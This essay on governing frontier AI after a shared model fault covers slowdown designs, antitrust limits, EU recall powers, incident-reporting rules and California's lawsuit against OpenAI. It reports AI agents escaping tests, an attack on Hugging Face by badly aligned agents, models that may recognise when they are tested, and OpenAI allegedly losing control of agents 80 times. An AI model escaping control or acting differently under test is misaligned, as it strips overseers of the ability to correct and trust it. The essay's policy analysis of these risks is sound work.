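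*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two main designs for a lasting slowdown. Governments could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or they could block new models until safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking models, because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers limiting computing power. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge a safety argument, particularly when models may recognise tests. After a shared failure, though, blocking models fits better because it makes each model's return depend on a repair. A limit on computing power would slow a company that had fixed the fault as much as one that hadn't.

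The US government has already shown that it can order a company to restrict a model quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the department cited national security concerns without defining them. A developer can't learn what to repair from an order like this, because it doesn't identify a fault.

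### The coordination problem

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two companies' models share a fault, and each company can pause its model or keep running it. If only one company pauses, the other takes $4 billion of business from it. Each running model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each company $100 billion, because the public and the courts would turn against both. On average, each running model therefore costs each company $1 billion.

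| Results in billions of dollars | B pauses | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +3 |
| A keeps running | A: +3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Company A does $3 billion better by running its model, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets $3 billion instead of nothing, and if B keeps running, A loses $2 billion instead of $5 billion. The same is true for B, so both keep running and lose $2 billion each, although they would have lost nothing if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of society does worse still, because the companies bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe.

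A penalty of more than $3 billion for running the model would make pausing the better choice for both companies, though it would have to be larger if a company could keep running the model in secret. Liability could have some of the same effect. If each company expected a catastrophe to cost it $500 billion, running its own model would cost it $5 billion on average. That is more than the $4 billion it could take from the other company, so it would pause even without an agreement.

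Amodei thinks the real payoffs are better for a careful company than this. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls the effect very strong, but his evidence is his own experience of recruiting. A safety practice that helps with hiring also costs much less than withdrawing a best-selling model.

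The stock market's reaction to a safety delay is hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster, but they might react differently if a company withdrew the product that earns most of its revenue.

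### Competition law

If competing companies try to escape the dilemma by agreeing to hold back products, they may break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens the rules for joint research, offers only partial protection.

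Four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to slow AI development, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

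Federal officials have been sceptical about a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement from both agencies saying that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats if they left out prices, output and business plans.

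Companies can therefore probably share incident reports and tests now, if they stick to technical matters. Agreeing on when to release or withdraw models is much riskier, because it directly concerns output.

Some critics object to the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect large companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. The critics have a point about private agreements, which would let the leading companies decide how much competition to allow. The objection is weaker against a public rule that covers only models as capable as one that has failed, because most newcomers have no such model. A public rule also removes the need for an agreement, since companies that stop on a regulator's orders are obeying the law,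 not making a deal with each other.

### Rivals abroad and verification

Foreign competitors limit how long American companies can wait. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reports. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, the American lead is probably too short to provide that time, so China would have to slow down too or the lead would have to grow. Amodei supports export controls partly to hold back Chinese developers.

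Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years and so would probably need international coordination, including with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, and neither can settle that from past experience.

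After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, a first step that Amodei's November essay welcomes. The hotline and the two governments' wider dialogue on AI are at the weak end of the range. One country could use them to warn the other about a fault it had found, which would be very useful after a common-cause failure, but they don't require anyone to stop.

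An agreement to stop also needs a way to check who has stopped. Customers can see that a public model has been withdrawn, but nobody outside the company can see whether its engineers are still using it. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's training delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates. Evaluators inside the company could largely solve this problem by confirming the dates. Amodei calls having such evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

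Checking another country's companies is harder. Big training runs need large data centres, which are difficult to hide, but an inspector who only measures electricity use can't tell whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A trained model can also run in many places other than where it was trained.

### The letter and the two essays

The public push for pacing began with employees. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people at leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by the day after it appeared in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request for government support for an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the ability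 to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown.

Amodei went further on 12 September because, he said, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His three-step plan called for evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of it within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

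In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Lifland quotes most of them at length.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models.
3. Outside evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.
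4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Regulation would slow the frontier itself, by limiting computing power for AI research or by blocking new models until safeguards catch up.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, after a well-defined administrative process. This power comes closest to a veto over a failed model's return. But the power to block a release covers new frontier models, and a company might argue that a repaired model isn't new. Such a law should state that returning a withdrawn model requires the same assessment as launching a new one.

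Lifland supports the first three parts and the power to block, although he thinks officials will have to make contested judgements because nobody can yet measure these risks well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also likes the proposals but worries that a company could write a risk report that meets the legal requirements and reveals very little. He agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

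OpenAI's proposal from the same day was softer. It relied on common standards and coordination between developers and didn't ask for a new law, as La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* observes.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and President Trump have both opposed a slowdown. Meta's model is one of the four that broke out of tests, so a voluntary halt without Meta would leave a model known to have the fault in use. Trump's opposition makes a binding federal rule less likely while he is in office, though he has backed the voluntary White House accord.

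### What Anthropic changed in November

Amodei announced several measures at once, and some headlines ran them together. Three of them restrict what Anthropic does with its models.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | When filters against misuse are good enough |
| Training delay | The start of pretraining for the next model, from November to January | Smaller-scale research | In January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
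| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Safety, alignment and security work | 14 days after training |

Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic said no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

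The training delay probably matters less than the wait, though it got most of the attention. Lifland's group estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although it thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects smaller-scale work to recover some of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Repeating the 14-day wait with each new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model of future progress with very wide uncertainty, so the ranking of the measures is more believable than the number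 of days.

Critics doubt that the measures were much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already mentioned the training delay in a stock market filing on 26 October, and that it released two upgraded models on 9 November. The blog also points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. Nolan reports that days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

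Of the three measures, the release pause most resembles a re-deployment decision, because it ends when a safeguard reaches a standard. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says the filters didn't yet meet the standard that more capable models require, but he doesn't say what the standard is. Publishing it would let outsiders check whether Anthropic had met it, and other companies could adopt it.

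### The power to recall a model

The European Union has the clearest legal power over a failed model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request measures to reduce that risk. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's commitments legally binding.

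A provider that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is only half of what each company in the invented example gained by running its model. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026 and doesn't appear to have used them for a recall so far.

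Article 93 also would not have applied to much of the danger in July, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the Act doesn't cover. The Commission could have acted against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale.

### Duties to report

Regulators can spot a common cause only if companies report their incidents, and the deadlines vary.

| Place | What the developer must report | Deadline |
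|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits from two to 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The reports go to different offices, so no single official would automatically see that four companies had reported the same behaviour. California's definition is also so narrow that it didn't cover even the Hugging Face attack. To find common causes, regulators need to hear about near misses and compare them quickly. A shared form that recorded the behaviour, the type of test, the tools and the supplier would let them apply the common-cause test to every new report.

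### The federal investigation and California's lawsuit

The FTC is investigating leading AI companies and can compare their records, which would be hard to do in a lawsuit against one company. The agency has ordered companies to delete models before, but those orders were over the misuse of people's data.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. His office alleges OpenAI promised the public strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The office also says OpenAI has obstructed the state's inquiries and has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims.

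OpenAI replied that its efforts to deal with the problem had been extensive and transparent, and included a technical report and an independent report. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google give his claim some support. But if other companies share the fault, that is a reason to act against them too, and it doesn't excuse what one company did after its own staff saw warnings.

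The two legal claims allow a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and remedy any nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court could count far more violations, but an order to change conduct would still matter more. For example, a judge could bar certain tests until OpenAI had installed specified safeguards.

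Such an order would set binding conditions for a restart, which no AI law discussed here does. Article 93 covers taking a general-purpose model off the market but has no procedure for bringing it back. A provider would presumably have to show that it had dealt with whatever the Commission objected to, and the commitments it made in a structured dialogue could become the standard for judging that. California and New York require reports and published safety frameworks but leave a model's return up to its developer.

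### Bringing several models back

After an industry-wide halt, each model should return when it passes its tests rather than on a common date. With a common date, either a company that had repaired its model well would have to wait for the slowest, or a badly repaired model would come back with the rest. Separate returns encourage companies to rush, because the first to return can win customers from the others. An outside body should therefore give every model the same tests, which the companies haven't seen, and publish the results of every attempt. If a contractor's test environments were part of the cause, someone else has to build the new ones.

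Companies should share what they learn about repairs, but it is risky for all of them to use the same one. Suppose four companies' repairs each have a 10% chance of failing. If the companies develop them separately and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If they copy a single repair, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. But separate repairs raise the chance that at least one fails from 10% to about 34%, so they are safer only if a single failure can be contained and the other companies' models can take over. Where even one failure would be a catastrophe, the companies should use the best repair anyone has found and test it much harder, because every model will share its weaknesses.
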